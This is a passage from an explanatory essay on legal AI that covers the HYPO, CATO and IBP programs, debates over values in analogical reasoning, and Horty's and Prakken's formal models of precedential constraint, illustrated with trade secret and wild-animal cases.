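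CATO's own answers had the same weakness. Aleven and Ashley again mixed them with the students' answers, and the grader, who did not know which were CATO's, ranked them among the best on the skills test but below average on the memo. This suggests that the teaching method was not the only problem. CATO's model of argument seems to cover individual moves well but not the judgement needed to combine them, so students can hardly learn that judgement from its examples.

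Desai and Ashley later changed only the way CATO taught distinguishing. In their version, CATO-Dial, the student plays a defence lawyer in a simulated courtroom, and the opposing lawyer exploits any difference that helps the wrong side. They tested both versions on undergraduates about to enter law school. The two groups did about equally well on most questions, but when they had to apply the skill to copyright, an unfamiliar area of law, the CATO-Dial students averaged 6.4 points out of 10 and the others 2.0. The skill of distinguishing therefore seems able to carry over to cases with entirely different factors. The evidence is thin, though, because only 22 of the 45 students who started provided usable results, and only seven of those had used the original program.

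### Predicting the winner

Neither HYPO nor CATO predicts who will win a case. Stefanie Brüninghaus, another of Ashley's students, worked with him on a program that does, called Issue-Based Prediction (IBP). IBP takes a new dispute as a list of CATO's factors and predicts the outcome using the case base and a small model of trade secret law. The model is taken from the Restatement of Torts, a text that consolidates American case law. It arranges CATO's five issues into the usual test for a trade secret claim, which requires that the information was valuable and kept secret, and that the defendant either obtained it by improper means or used it in breach of a confidential relationship.

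IBP also grades factors by strength. A knock-out factor stands for conduct that trade secret law plainly condemns or encourages, and its presence raises its side's chance of winning by at least 80 per cent over the usual rate. Deception by the defendant is one, and a complete lack of security measures is another. A weak factor raises the chance by less than 20 per cent. The program of Brüninghaus and Ashley works roughly like this:

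1. Find the issues that the new dispute raises, ignoring any issue on which there are only weak factors.
2. For each issue, check the factors that bear on it. If they all favour one side, that side wins the issue.
3. If they conflict, retrieve the past cases that contain all the same factors on that issue. If one side won every one of them, it wins the issue.
4. If the past results are mixed, favour the side that won more often, provided that knock-out factors absent from the new dispute can explain the exceptions. If they cannot, make no prediction on the issue.
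5. If no past case contains all the factors, drop some of them and search again.
6. Combine the results for the separate issues according to the model.

Desai and Ashley include identical products among the factors in Mason's dispute, and with that factor the case raises four of the five issues. Mason wins on secrecy because he took security measures and no factor on that issue counts against him. He wins on the use of the information because the products were identical. Nothing suggests improper means, so he has to show a breach of confidence. The factors on this issue conflict, because he disclosed the recipe in negotiations but the agent knew that it was confidential. Both Bryce and a case that Boeing won against Sierracin contain this combination, and if IBP had only these two cases, it would decide the issue for Mason. The factors also conflict on the value of the information, because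 his product was unique but could be reverse-engineered. Neither of the two cases contains that pair, so IBP would have to find others.

A lawyer for the distillery would object to the result because the defendants in both Bryce and Boeing had signed non-disclosure agreements, which may be why they lost. IBP would not use this difference as long as the past cases all had the same outcome, whereas CATO would print it as a distinction.

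The program also has to infer who won each issue from who won the whole case. If the plaintiff won, the information must have been both valuable and secret, because the model requires both. But a defendant may have won on a single issue, so a defendant's win is weak evidence about the others. The search for knock-out factors partly corrects for this, because it can attribute the result to some other feature of the case.

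### Cases alone and cases arranged under a theory

Brüninghaus and Ashley tested IBP on CATO's 148 cases and 36 more. For comparison, they made predictions from the cases that HYPO's and CATO's methods rank as most relevant, from the legal model without any cases, and with standard machine-learning programs. Bench-Capon reports these results, among others:

| Method | Knowledge it used besides the factors | Correct, out of all cases | Correct, when it made a prediction |
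|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Issues and past cases | 91.4% | 91.9% |
| Rule learner | Patterns learned from past cases | 88% | not given |
| Naive Bayes, a statistical classifier | Patterns learned from past cases | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| CATO | Past cases and the factor hierarchy | about 78% | about 89% |
| IBP's model alone | Issues | about 73% | about 87% |
| HYPO | Past cases | 68.3% | 93.4% |

(The figures for CATO and for the model alone are approximate because Bench-Capon's counts for them do not add up to the number of cases.)

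Brüninghaus and Ashley found that IBP predicted outcomes more accurately than all its competitors, by a statistically significant margin, and that its accuracy fell when they removed either of its two sources of knowledge.

The last column shows that when HYPO made a prediction, it was right slightly more often than IBP. It came last because it made no prediction in 50 disputes, while IBP abstained in only one. By Bench-Capon's counts, IBP made 49 more predictions than HYPO and got 43 more right. Replacing each of HYPO's abstentions with a coin toss raised its score to 81.7 per cent, still well short of IBP's. Predictions from cases alone were therefore reliable when HYPO made them, though the disputes it left out were probably harder. The legal model mainly increased the number of disputes whose outcomes could be predicted from the same cases.

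IBP compares cases one issue at a time. HYPO has to find a past case that resembles the whole dispute, and the most similar cases often favor opposing sides. IBP needs only a case with the same conflict on one issue, so a precedent about a defendant who lied to get a formula can help decide whether another company took enough care to keep its formula secret, even if that company's competitor never lied. This affects whether decided cases can apply to enough new ones.

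The two machine-learning programs had no model of the issues, but they came within about five percentage points of IBP. Much of the information needed to predict a winner must therefore be in the factors, which every method in the table received as input. Part of IBP's advantage over the two programs is that it can explain a prediction by naming the issues and cases behind it.

People assigned the factors after reading the courts' opinions, which judges write to justify the result they have reached. Some opinions discuss both the precautions a company took and those it neglected. For IBP, the coders kept whichever of the two opposing factors the court seemed to emphasise more. A court that rules against a company is likely to dwell on what it neglected, so the chosen factors may partly reflect the outcome. The program would probably predict less accurately for a lawyer who codes a dispute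 before trial, when there is no opinion to read.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating the test because they don't have access to most of the coded cases. Bench-Capon lists later programs that scored between about 78 and 97 per cent on trade secret disputes, but they were tested on only 32 cases, so one mistake lowers a score by about three percentage points. Ashley and Matthias Grabmair have since agreed to re-implement the algorithm as an open-source tool called openlcbr, according to *Issue-Based Prediction Basics*.

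IBP's theory only lists what a plaintiff has to prove. Like HYPO, it doesn't explain why the law protects trade secrets. Lawyers drew the theory largely from earlier decisions, so it is closer to a summary of many cases than to a competing source of norms. It gives no guidance when the factors on a single issue conflict and no past case contains the same conflict. Mason's cocktail, for example, was unique but easy to copy. If no court had faced that combination, IBP's model would give no reason to prefer either factor.

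## Which likenesses matter: values behind the comparison of cases

Mason's cocktail was unique, but any competent bartender could have copied it. A lawyer deciding which fact matters more would probably ask what trade secret law is for. The uniqueness of the drink counts for a lot if the law exists to reward people who invent valuable things, but how the distillery got the recipe matters more if it exists to punish cheating. HYPO and CATO don't take the law's purpose into account. A legal scholar and two researchers in the field have separately argued that a program can't compare cases properly without doing so.

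### Sunstein's objection

Can a computer reason by analogy? Sunstein (2001), in *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*, answers "Not yet". His example is a copilot whom an airline fires for refusing to fly a plane that he believes to be unsafe. Employers in the copilot's state can normally fire people for any reason or none, but Sunstein supposes that the courts have made some exceptions and refused to make others:

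| An employer may not fire someone for | An employer may fire someone for |
|---|---|
| Refusing to commit a crime | Smoking on the premises |
| Obtaining workers' compensation | Reporting possible regulatory violations by a bank |
| Helping the police with a possible crime by the employer | Political activity outside work for a candidate the employer dislikes |

Sunstein imagines the comparisons HYPO might produce for the copilot's case. The copilot resembles an employee who refuses to commit perjury, because in both cases the employer's conduct threatens other people. But flying the plane would not be a crime, and an airline has a legitimate interest in leaving safety judgments to pilots rather than copilots. The bank case may be closer, although a bad decision about a plane can kill many people. These points would be useful to a lawyer on either side, but they don't determine how a judge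 should rule.

His argument has four steps:

1. An analogy depends on relevant similarities, so a court cannot establish one by counting similarities.
2. A similarity is relevant only under a principle that explains the earlier decision and justifies treating the new case the same way.
3. Identifying that principle takes an evaluative judgment.
4. HYPO retrieves cases and lists their similarities and differences, but it makes no evaluative judgments.

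Sunstein concludes that HYPO does not reason by analogy. He regards it as an upscale version of LEXIS, a commercial legal database, and thinks lawyers would benefit from having it.

He defends the third step with two principles that a court might adopt. Under the first, an employer may never fire someone for an objectively reasonable judgment that a course of action is necessary to save lives. Under the second, an employer may always fire someone who refuses a reasonable, job-related order from a superior, unless the order requires a crime. Both are consistent with all six precedents, because none involved a danger to life and the only employee who won after refusing an order had refused to commit a crime. But the two principles give opposite results for the copilot.

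To choose between them, a court could ask whether a copilot's right to refuse would make flying safer on balance, or whether copilots would delay flights over trivial concerns. It could also ask which principle fits better with the legal system's other values. Sunstein admits that judges may not know the answers to the factual questions, but HYPO's case base contains nothing that would help answer them.

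Sunstein makes an exception for disputes in which the precedents leave no real choice. If a court has held that an employer may not fire someone for helping the authorities investigate drug use, it is hard to think of a principle that would allow firing someone for helping them investigate tax fraud. He accepts that a program with a full stock of precedents could resolve such a dispute. He also leaves open whether later programs might propose rival principles, test their consequences and estimate which of them most people in a community would accept.

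The second step is more open to doubt than the third. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote that "analogy without theory is blind", but Sunstein finds this too simple, because comparing cases can help people discover which principles they are committed to. *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, an article in the University of Chicago Law Review, goes further and argues that an analogy begins with a perception of similarity, which depends on a person's knowledge and training. An experienced employment lawyer may therefore see the copilot as a whistleblower before she can state any principle. This is a plausible account of how lawyers find analogies. But the airline's lawyer has had the same training and sees insubordination, so one of them has to give the judge a reason.

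The reason can be narrower than a theory of justice. Both of Sunstein's principles are about firing people, and someone who cares mainly about efficient markets could accept either, as could someone who cares mainly about human dignity. They are the sort of modest reason people often share in an incompletely theorized agreement. So the objection doesn't rule out drawing norms from cases without a general theory, but it means the verdicts alone are not enough.

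### Ashley's answer

In 2001, the *University of Chicago Law School Roundtable* (Volume 8, Issue 1) published Sunstein's essay and a joint piece by Ashley, Karl Branting, Howard Margolis and Sunstein on how computers "think" like lawyers. Ashley's *An AI model of case-based legal argument from a jurisprudential viewpoint* (2002) compared CATO in detail with legal theorists' accounts of analogy. In those accounts, a low-level legal principle makes a similarity relevant, and the reasoner arrives at the principle by comparing cases and adjusting it in light of them.

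Ashley holds that CATO implements a form of this adjustment, since students can use it to test a legal hypothesis against its cases. The student who revised his theory about security measures in the early trial did something similar. Ashley also claims that CATO has an advantage because, unlike the theorists' accounts, it explains in detail how to interpret the same cited case in several ways, by downplaying or emphasising a distinction in terms of the purposes of the law.

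This answers part of the objection well. A program can evidently produce a small principle that would make two cases alike, as CATO does when it downplays the missing non-disclosure agreement by arguing that Mason and the plaintiff in Bryce both tried to keep their secrets. But CATO produces the opposite reading just as readily when it argues for the distillery. In the trial it was the student who adjusted the theory, and Sunstein asked how to choose between two principles that both fit.

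Someone might also defend the programs by arguing that programmers already make the evaluative judgment when they assign directions to dimensions and factors by hand. A programmer coding the copilot's dispute might enter "refusal protected lives" as a factor for the employee and "disobeyed a superior" as a factor for the employer. Both assignments are evaluative judgments, and without them a program could not distinguish relevant differences from irrelevant ones.

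They are also the easy judgments. The airline's lawyer would hardly deny that protecting lives counts for something, but she would say it counts for less than the chain of command. The directions of the two factors do not settle which matters more. HYPO leaves such conflicts to the precedents, which works if some court has already faced the same conflict, but none of Sunstein's six precedents contains both factors.

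### The fox, the ducks and the fish

Donald Berman and Carole Hafner had raised a related objection from inside the field in 1993. They argued that programs such as HYPO compared the facts of cases but left out the purposes of the law, which they called "the missing link". Bench-Capon traces the later value-based theories of case law to their critique. Their illustration, which researchers have used ever since, consists of three old disputes over wild animals:

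- In Pierson v. Post, the plaintiff was hunting a fox on open land with a horse and hounds. The defendant killed the fox and carried it off. The plaintiff lost because he had never had possession of it.
- In Keeble v. Hickeringill, the plaintiff made his living by luring wild ducks to his own pond and shooting them for sale. The defendant maliciously fired guns to scare them away. The plaintiff won.
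- In Young v. Hitchens, both sides were commercial fishermen. The plaintiff was closing his nets around some fish when the defendant sped into the gap, spread his own net and took them. The defendant won.

Bench-Capon and Sartor, in *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values*, describe the three disputes with four factors. They connect each factor to a value, meaning a social good that a court promotes by deciding for the side the factor favours:

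| Factor | Favours | Value | Present in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff had not caught the animal | Defendant | Less litigation | Fox, ducks, fish |
| Plaintiff was earning his living | Plaintiff | Productivity | Ducks, fish |
| Plaintiff was on his own land | Plaintiff | Enjoyment of property | Ducks |
| Defendant was earning his living | Defendant | Productivity | Fish |

The first row needs some explanation. If courts compensated hunters for animals they had merely chased, anyone who missed his quarry could sue whoever caught it. A clear requirement of possession prevents many of these lawsuits.

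Suppose the fishermen's dispute is still undecided and the other two cases are precedents. By HYPO's test, the duck case is more on point than the fox case, because it shares two factors with the fishermen's case and the fox case shares only one of those. The plaintiff therefore cites the duck case. The defendant distinguishes it on the grounds that the duck hunter was on his own land and the man who scared his ducks was not trying to make a living from them. Bench-Capon and Sartor point out that systems like HYPO can produce these arguments but contain no justification for treating such differences as significant or insignificant.

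### One dispute, two orderings

Their own model assumes that a past decision reveals a preference. The duck hunter won although he had not caught the ducks, so the court must have ranked some factor in his favour above his lack of possession. Replacing each factor with the value behind it turns this into a preference between values. Prakken's *An exercise in formalising teleological case-based reasoning* (2002) also took up Berman and Hafner's challenge, with a method for using values to argue about whether a distinction is relevant.

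Bench-Capon and Sartor treat each side in a dispute as building a theory. The theory lists the cases and factors that the side considers relevant, the rules that follow from those factors, and preferences among rules and among values. It explains a case if one of its rules gives the actual outcome and no opposing rule that applies to the case defeats that rule. Opposing rules defeat each other unless the theory includes a preference for one of them. The preference between two rules is always the same as the preference between the values they promote.

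The plaintiff in the fish case can build a simple theory from only two factors, his failure to catch the fish and the fact that he was earning his living. The duck case shows that earning a living outweighs the lack of possession, so productivity ranks above reducing litigation. The fisherman therefore wins. The fox hunter still loses, because he was not earning a living and has nothing to set against his lack of possession.

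The defendant replies by adding the hunter's ownership of the land to the theory. The duck case then shows only that productivity and property together rank above less litigation, and no longer shows how productivity alone ranks. The defendant then adds that less litigation ranks above productivity alone, and he wins the fish case.

He also has another way to win. He can accept the plaintiff's ranking and point out that he was earning a living too. A decision for him would then promote both productivity and less litigation, while a decision for the plaintiff would promote only productivity. Bench-Capon and Sartor report that, on Berman and Hafner's reading, the judges in Young v. Hitchens seem to have used this theory. The three theories compare as follows:

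| | Plaintiff's theory | Defendant's first theory | Defendant's second theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors used | Not caught; plaintiff's living | Not caught; plaintiff's living; plaintiff's land | Not caught; plaintiff's living; defendant's living |
| Ordering of values | Productivity above less litigation | Productivity with property above less litigation; less litigation above productivity alone | Productivity above less litigation; the two together above productivity alone |
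| Fox | Defendant wins | Defendant wins | Defendant wins |
| Ducks | Plaintiff wins | Plaintiff wins | Plaintiff wins |
| Fish | **Plaintiff wins** | **Defendant wins** | **Defendant wins** |

All three theories fit both precedents. A judge who held the plaintiff's theory and one who held the defendant's first theory could agree for years about the fox and the ducks, and discover their disagreement only when the fishermen's case came to court. Likewise, when people agree on verdicts but not on theory, their agreement covers the cases already decided and may end at the next one, as it does for Sunstein's copilot.

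The plaintiff's theory and the defendant's second theory also rank productivity and less litigation in the same order, but they give opposite results because they include different factors. Knowing how a court ranks its values is therefore not always enough to predict its ruling.

### Choosing between theories

Bench-Capon and Sartor suggest preferring theories that explain more cases, contain no contradictory preferences, use fewer factors and rely less on arbitrary preferences. They call a preference arbitrary if it explains no precedent and merely gives the theory's builder the result he wants. The defendant's claim that less litigation ranks above productivity alone is an example. His second theory also needs a preference that no precedent supports, but they find this one easier to accept, because promoting two good values should normally be better than promoting only one of them. They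 would not make this a general rule, since some values may interfere with each other.

The plaintiff's theory seems strong by these standards because it has few factors and no arbitrary preference. It is simple because he left out the land and the defendant's livelihood, and the defendant can bring either back in. Bench-Capon and Sartor call this a conflict between simplicity and safety. A theory with more factors is harder to upset, but some of the added factors may have played no part in the earlier decisions. They say that someone has to go back to the full text of the judgments to find out, and that no general rule can settle the matter. Their formal model thus relies on the kind of reading that Sunstein thought HYPO could not do.

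A further decision can sometimes settle it. In a dispute exactly like the duck case except that the hunter works on common land, the hunter would win under the plaintiff's theory and the defendant's second theory but lose under the defendant's first. A decision for him would leave no reason to think that the land mattered, while a decision against him would give a reason to include the additional factor. Norms drawn from cases can therefore become more definite as courts decide more cases, although someone has to decide the common-land case before any theory can use it.

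If precedents don't settle a case and both sides have consistent theories, Bench-Capon and Sartor think the two sides can only argue about which values to promote. They think a judge's role is to articulate the priorities the community holds. In their view, someone who rejects those priorities is no longer arguing from precedent and is instead arguing about politics or general morality.

### One fact with two directions

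All three theories depend on the same four factors, and the factors themselves are open to dispute. In place of "had not caught the animal", Bench-Capon and Sartor consider a scale of the plaintiff's control over it:

no contact → seen → started → wounded → mortally wounded → captured

An animal is "started" when the hunter has driven it from cover. A programmer can turn this scale into a factor by choosing a point on it. If the point is capture, anything less is a reason to decide for the defendant, whereas if it is the start of the chase, that point and everything above it are reasons to decide for the plaintiff. The fox hunter had given chase but caught nothing, so his pursuit counts against him if the programmer chooses capture and for him if the programmer chooses the start of the chase. The two factors also promote different values. Deciding against hunters with little control discourages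 lawsuits, and deciding for those with a lot of control protects property.

The judges did not agree on a threshold either. The judgment in the fox case uses the phrase "caught or mortally wounded", a lower threshold than capture. A dissenting judge considered fox hunting so useful that the law should protect it.

The dissent suggests another change. Foxes threaten farmers, and Bench-Capon and Sartor remark that the right factor may have been one for plaintiffs who were earning a living or acting out of concern for their neighbours. This factor would favour the fox hunter, and it would also change the fish case. Pierson v. Post would become a precedent in which a plaintiff with a useful purpose lost because he had not caught the animal. The fisherman also had a useful purpose and had not caught the fish, and his opponent was earning a living too. The defendant would then win on the precedents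 alone, without any ordering of values, and the plaintiff's simple theory would no longer fit the fox case.

Assigning directions by hand can therefore involve more than easy judgments. Saving lives clearly counts in favour of a copilot, but whether an unfinished hunt counts for or against the hunter is close to the question the court had to decide, so a programmer who records it as a single factor has already taken a side.

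### Values behind trade secret law

Values also help with trade secrets. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *The Roles of Dimensions and Values in Legal CBR*, take five values from earlier work on that area of law:

- Plaintiffs should make reasonable efforts to protect their information.
- The information should be worth something.
- Defendants should not use criminal or dubious means to get it.
- Defendants should be free to obtain it by legitimate means, such as their own research.
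- People should respect confidentiality agreements.

In their account, values resolve conflicts between factors and also explain why each factor is on the list, since courts have to consider whatever is needed to serve the law's purposes. A company's security measures matter because one purpose of the law is to encourage companies to protect their secrets, while considering the colour of the product would serve none of the five purposes. HYPO's list of dimensions included no such justification.

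Their analysis includes a preference that bears on Mason's cocktail. Useful information counts as valuable unless it is available elsewhere, so the freedom to obtain information by legitimate means outranks the information's value. Whether this preference settles the conflict between uniqueness and ease of copying depends on what "available" means. If it covers a drink that any bartender could work out, the distillery wins that issue. Mason's lawyer would answer that the distillery did not work the recipe out, because Mason had told it to the distillery's agent in confidence.

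Atkinson and Bench-Capon also let the preference between two values vary by issue, whereas Bench-Capon and Sartor's model uses one ordering throughout. This flexibility seems right for law, where honesty may matter more to one question than to another. It also makes a court's preference on one issue weaker evidence of its preference on another.

### Searching for an ordering

Values are attractive mainly because they let a few decisions cover many disputes. *Some Observations on Modelling Case Based Reasoning With Formal Argument Models* (Bench-Capon, 1999) works through an imaginary area of law with three factors for each side. Each side can have any combination of its three factors, which makes eight combinations per side and 64 possible conflicts. By Bench-Capon's count, two precedents settle only seven of the 64.

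In principle, enough precedents would settle all 64 conflicts and leave no hard cases. But CATO has 13 factors for each side, which allow about 67 million possible conflicts, and only 148 cases. Each precedent settles more than one conflict, and many combinations will never occur, but the gap is still enormous. Ranking values narrows the gap. If a court has preferred increasing productivity to reducing litigation in a case about ducks, a program can apply that preference to any other pair of factors that promote the same two values.

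Two programs have automated parts of this work. AGATHA, which Alison Chorley developed with Bench-Capon, searches for theories that explain a set of decided cases well. VJAP, which Matthias Grabmair developed, learns from past trade secret cases how much weight to give a decision's effects on different values, and uses those weights to predict outcomes. People still have to specify the factors and values for both programs. Choosing the best-fitting theory also couldn't settle the fish case, since the plaintiff's and the defendant's theories both explain the fox and the ducks. With more cases it could, but the result would be an estimate of what courts have preferred, and a court would need some other argument to decide whether those preferences were justified.

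Some comparisons go beyond any list of factors. Bench-Capon notes that researchers have treated the fox, the ducks and the fish as relevantly similar to the disputed baseball in Popov v. Hayashi, because in each case people were pursuing the thing they disputed. Someone listing factors for hunting disputes in 1993 would have had little reason to include baseballs. In *Reasoning with Legal Cases*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2019) argue that some analogies depend on such real-world features, and that a program would need comprehensive common-sense knowledge to draw or criticise them. Writing before today's large language models existed, they thought that programs would probably never manage this for novel situations.

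## When a past case binds: the logic of precedential constraint

In the fishermen's dispute, a judge could rule for either side without contradicting the decisions about the fox and the ducks. If the next plaintiff had been another duck hunter with the same complaint about a malicious neighbour, the judge would have had no such choice. Precedential constraint is the set of outcomes that past decisions permit or require in a new case. HYPO and CATO generate arguments for both sides of every dispute, so they don't determine this set. In *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011), John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, treats precedent as a kind of logic in which earlier decisions constrain later courts but leave them some freedom to respond to new facts. He sets out two versions, the result model and the reason model.

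Both models describe disputes by factors of the kind CATO uses. Five are enough for an example:

| Label | Factor | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | The defendant deceived the plaintiff | Plaintiff |
| p2 | The plaintiff took security measures | Plaintiff |
| p3 | The defendant had agreed not to disclose the information | Plaintiff |
| d1 | The plaintiff had told outsiders | Defendant |
| d2 | Competitors already knew the information | Defendant |

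Each factor can be present or absent, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible situations. In 21 of them, each side has at least one factor in its favour. In 10, all the factors present favour the same side, and in one, no factors are present.

Suppose courts have decided only one dispute, which a company won. The company had told outsiders its secret (d1), but it had taken security measures (p2) and the defendant had deceived it (p1).

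### The result model

If a plaintiff won with a certain set of facts, a plaintiff with a stronger set should win too. Lawyers call this a fortiori reasoning, and in the result model it is all there is to precedent. Let W be the factors that favoured the winner of the past case and L the factors that favoured the loser. Let W′ and L′ be the factors that favour the same two sides in the new dispute. The past case binds if

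W ⊆ W′ and L′ ⊆ L

For a past case to bind, the new dispute must contain every factor that favored the earlier winner and no factor favoring the other side that was absent from the earlier case.

The company's victory therefore settles every situation that contains p1 and p2 but not d2. There are four of these, since p3 and d1 can each be present or absent. In two of them, no factor favors the defendant, so a court would not need a precedent to decide them. A third repeats the facts of the past case. The fourth is the only new dispute with factors on both sides, and in that one the plaintiff has all three of its factors while the defendant has only the disclosure to outsiders.

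### The reason model

The result model uses only the facts of a case and which side won, and ignores the judge's explanation of the decision. In *Do precedents create rules?* (2005), the legal philosopher Grant Lamond argued that a precedent is a decision on the balance of reasons in one case, and that later courts must treat that decision as correct. Horty's reason model formalizes this idea.

Each decided case now includes the court's reason, R, which consists of one or more of the factors that favoured the winner. The court judged that R outweighed all the factors that favoured the loser, L, so the decision ranks any set of factors that contains R above any set drawn from L. A case base is inconsistent if it ranks each of two sets above the other. If the case base is consistent, a later court must decide for one side when deciding for the other would make it inconsistent, whatever reason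 the court gave.

Suppose the first court said that the company won because the defendant had deceived it. The reason is then p1 alone, and the decision ranks p1 above d1. It now settles the eight situations that contain p1 but not d2. In four of them, again, no factor favors the defendant. In the other four, the defendant deceived a plaintiff who had told outsiders, and the plaintiff must win even if it had taken no security measures.

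A court could also read the decision as a strict rule that deception always wins. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes a strict model of this type, in which a precedent binds whenever its reason applies. The three readings of the first case compare as follows:

| Reading | The plaintiff must win if | Situations settled | Of these, with factors for both sides |
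|---|---|---|---|
| Result model | p1 and p2 are present, d2 is absent | 4 | 2 |
| Reason model | p1 is present, d2 is absent | 8 | 4 |
| Strict model | p1 is present | 16 | 12 |

The strict model does not allow a later court to distinguish a precedent. In the reason model, a later court can distinguish the first decision if competitors in the new case already knew the information, because the first court never weighed deception against that fact.

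The result model is a special case of the reason model. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) obtains it by making every factor on the winner's side part of the reason. If a later judge argues that the first court relied on the deception and the security measures together, the eight settled situations shrink to four. The reason model therefore settles more situations than the result model only as long as judges agree on the earlier court's reason, and the case of the snail in the ginger beer showed that a judgment can have many readings.

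Prakken, in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, proved that a simple test shows whether a consistent case base settles a dispute. Rather than check every possible decision for contradictions, it is enough to find one past case whose reason is fully present in the new dispute (R ⊆ W′) and whose loser had every factor that the same side has now (L′ ⊆ L). The opponent then has no relevant difference with which to distinguish the past case. CATO would likewise list none, except that the reason model does not count factors that were present but formed no part of the court's reason.

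### A second court distinguishes the first

The next dispute has the same facts as the first, except that competitors already knew the information (d2). The defendant's lawyer points to this difference, and the court agrees that the information was no longer secret. It decides for the defendant, with d2 as its reason. This decision ranks d2 above p1 and p2 together.

The two decisions are consistent because the first court ranked deception above disclosure to outsiders, and the second court left that ranking in place. The second court could have decided for either side, but the first decision limited the reasons it could give. If it had decided for the defendant because of the disclosure to outsiders alone, it would have ranked disclosure above deception, reversing the first court's ranking.

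The court did have a choice between a broad and a narrow reason. By relying on d2 alone, it settled eight more situations for the defendant, namely all those with d2 but not p3. If it had relied on d1 and d2 together, it would have settled only four.

A third court then hears a dispute with one factor on each side. The defendant had agreed not to disclose the information, and competitors already knew it. This court decides for the plaintiff because a promise is a promise, and so ranks p3 above d2. The number of settled situations grows like this (in brackets, those among the 21 with factors for both sides):

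| Decided cases | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 (2) | 8 (4) |
| First and second | 8 (5) | 16 (10) |
| All three | 15 (9) | 22 (14) |

Each of the three courts had to compare a few factors in one dispute and avoid reversing a comparison that an earlier court had made. None of them needed a theory of trade secrets. The first judge may have thought that the law exists to punish cheating, the second that it should protect only real secrets, and the third may have cared mostly about contracts. Unlike Bench-Capon and Sartor's theories, the models also don't require judges to rank values.

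A drawback is that the norms depend on who decided first. Suppose the first court to weigh deception against disclosure to outsiders had heard a dispute with only those two factors and had ranked disclosure higher. A later judge who found the deception outrageous could still have decided for the company with security measures, but only by making those measures part of her reason. The final ranking would have been different even though no judge's convictions had changed. Both models also assume that a judge should respect an earlier ranking that she thinks is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no consensus on the rational basis for the force of arguments from precedent, or on whether they have any.

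### Why much stays open

After three decisions, the reason model still leaves seven of the 21 contested situations open. The courts have ranked deception above disclosure to outsiders, competitors' knowledge above deception, and a promise above competitors' knowledge. One of the open situations is a dispute in which the defendant has broken a promise and the only factor in his favour is that the plaintiff disclosed the information to outsiders. This is surprising because, if the three decisions are read as a single scale, the promise ranks highest and disclosure lowest, so the plaintiff should win easily.

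The reason model doesn't require this, because Horty's definition, as Prakken restates it, never combines the rankings from several cases into a chain and counts only a direct reversal as inconsistent. A court could therefore rank disclosure above the promise and complete a circle. This apparent defect has some justification. Competitors' knowledge may have outweighed deception because the plaintiff had nothing left to lose, which has little to do with how much a promise weighs. A model that combined the rankings would assume that each reason has the same weight regardless of which other reasons are present.

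Prakken works through another open dispute. A company took security measures and the defendant bribed one of its employees, but the company had told outsiders and the product could be reverse-engineered. There are two precedents:

- A plaintiff won who had taken security measures and whom the defendant had deceived, although the plaintiff had told outsiders and the information was obtainable elsewhere.
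- A plaintiff lost who had told outsiders and whose information was obtainable elsewhere, although the defendant had bribed an employee.

Under the result model, neither precedent binds. The new plaintiff's case is weaker than the first plaintiff's, because nobody deceived him and his product can be reverse-engineered. It is stronger than the second plaintiff's, because he took security measures and his information was not obtainable elsewhere. Comparing these differences can't show which precedent is closer. Prakken proves that whenever two precedents with opposite outcomes both differ from a new dispute in ways that matter, neither list of differences contains the other. The moped and the wheelchair in the park tied for the same reason.

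With a realistic number of factors, a lawyer can nearly always find a difference between a new case and a precedent, as *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) points out for a set as large as CATO's. The reason model makes some of these differences irrelevant, but far from enough of them. The paper proposes applying the models to one issue at a time, much as IBP does. A question about a company's precautions towards outsiders, for example, may depend on only two factors, which leaves four combinations to settle. By this reckoning, fewer than 150 precedents would settle every question in the tree of issues, even under the result model.

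Canavotto and Horty's *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* generalizes the suggestion so that past decisions also constrain how later courts resolve the intermediate questions between the basic facts and the final verdict. The saving is large, but it depends on the tree, which someone has to draw before any case can settle a branch of it. Real disputes also don't reliably provide a case for each gap.

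Some gaps arise because factors are either present or absent. Horty has extended his models to dimensions, which can take a range of values. If a plaintiff who told 100 outsiders lost, one who told 150 must also lose unless something else makes his case stronger, while one who told seven may still win. Prakken observes that it is often hard to say whether a value counts for or against a side, so his version requires the programmer to record only which side a change in the value helps. This would have avoided some of the difficulty Bench-Capon and Sartor had with the fox case. A programmer would not have to decide whether an unfinished chase favours the hunter, only that more control over the animal is better for him than less.

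### When past cases conflict

So far we have assumed that earlier courts respected each other's rankings. Suppose a fourth court hears a case in which the defendant deceived a company that had taken no security measures and had disclosed its information to outsiders. The only factors are the deception (p1) and the disclosure (d1), and the court decides for the defendant because of the disclosure.

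Under the reason model, this decision contradicts the first, which ranked deception above disclosure. Under the result model, it only distinguishes the first case, because the first company had taken security measures and this one had not. Whether the case law is contradictory can therefore depend on how much weight later readers give to the courts' explanations.

Prakken shows that if a single careless judgment makes the case base inconsistent, the reason model can no longer guide any decision. The model requires an outcome when every decision that keeps the case base consistent favours it. No additional decision can make an inconsistent case base consistent, so this condition holds trivially for both sides. Both the plaintiff and the defendant must then win every future dispute, even one about a broken promise to which neither of the conflicting cases is relevant. The result model applies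 one past case at a time, so the conflict affects only the disputes that the conflicting cases reach. A designer could get the same protection in the reason model by using Prakken's simple test as the definition.

Two precedents can still require opposite outcomes in a new dispute, but only if they already conflicted with each other. If a plaintiff's win and a defendant's win both bind the new dispute under the result model, then the facts of the defendant's win were at least as good for the plaintiff as the facts of the plaintiff's win. Whichever court decided later should have followed the earlier decision.

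In *When Precedents Clash*, Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024) agree with Canavotto (2022) that it is unrealistic to expect real case law to be consistent. They extend Horty's original models to include which court made each decision and when. A higher court's decisions bind the courts below it, and some courts are also bound by their own decisions. A court can overrule a lower court's decisions and, under certain conditions, its own. A decision is *per incuriam* if the court overlooked a binding precedent. The same court may later disregard such a decision, but a lower court may not.

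Their example uses a simplified version of the English courts, and it also has three factors for the plaintiff and two for the defendant. With the labels from above, but as a separate series of decisions, it looks like this:

| Order | Court | Factors | Winner | Effect on the new dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
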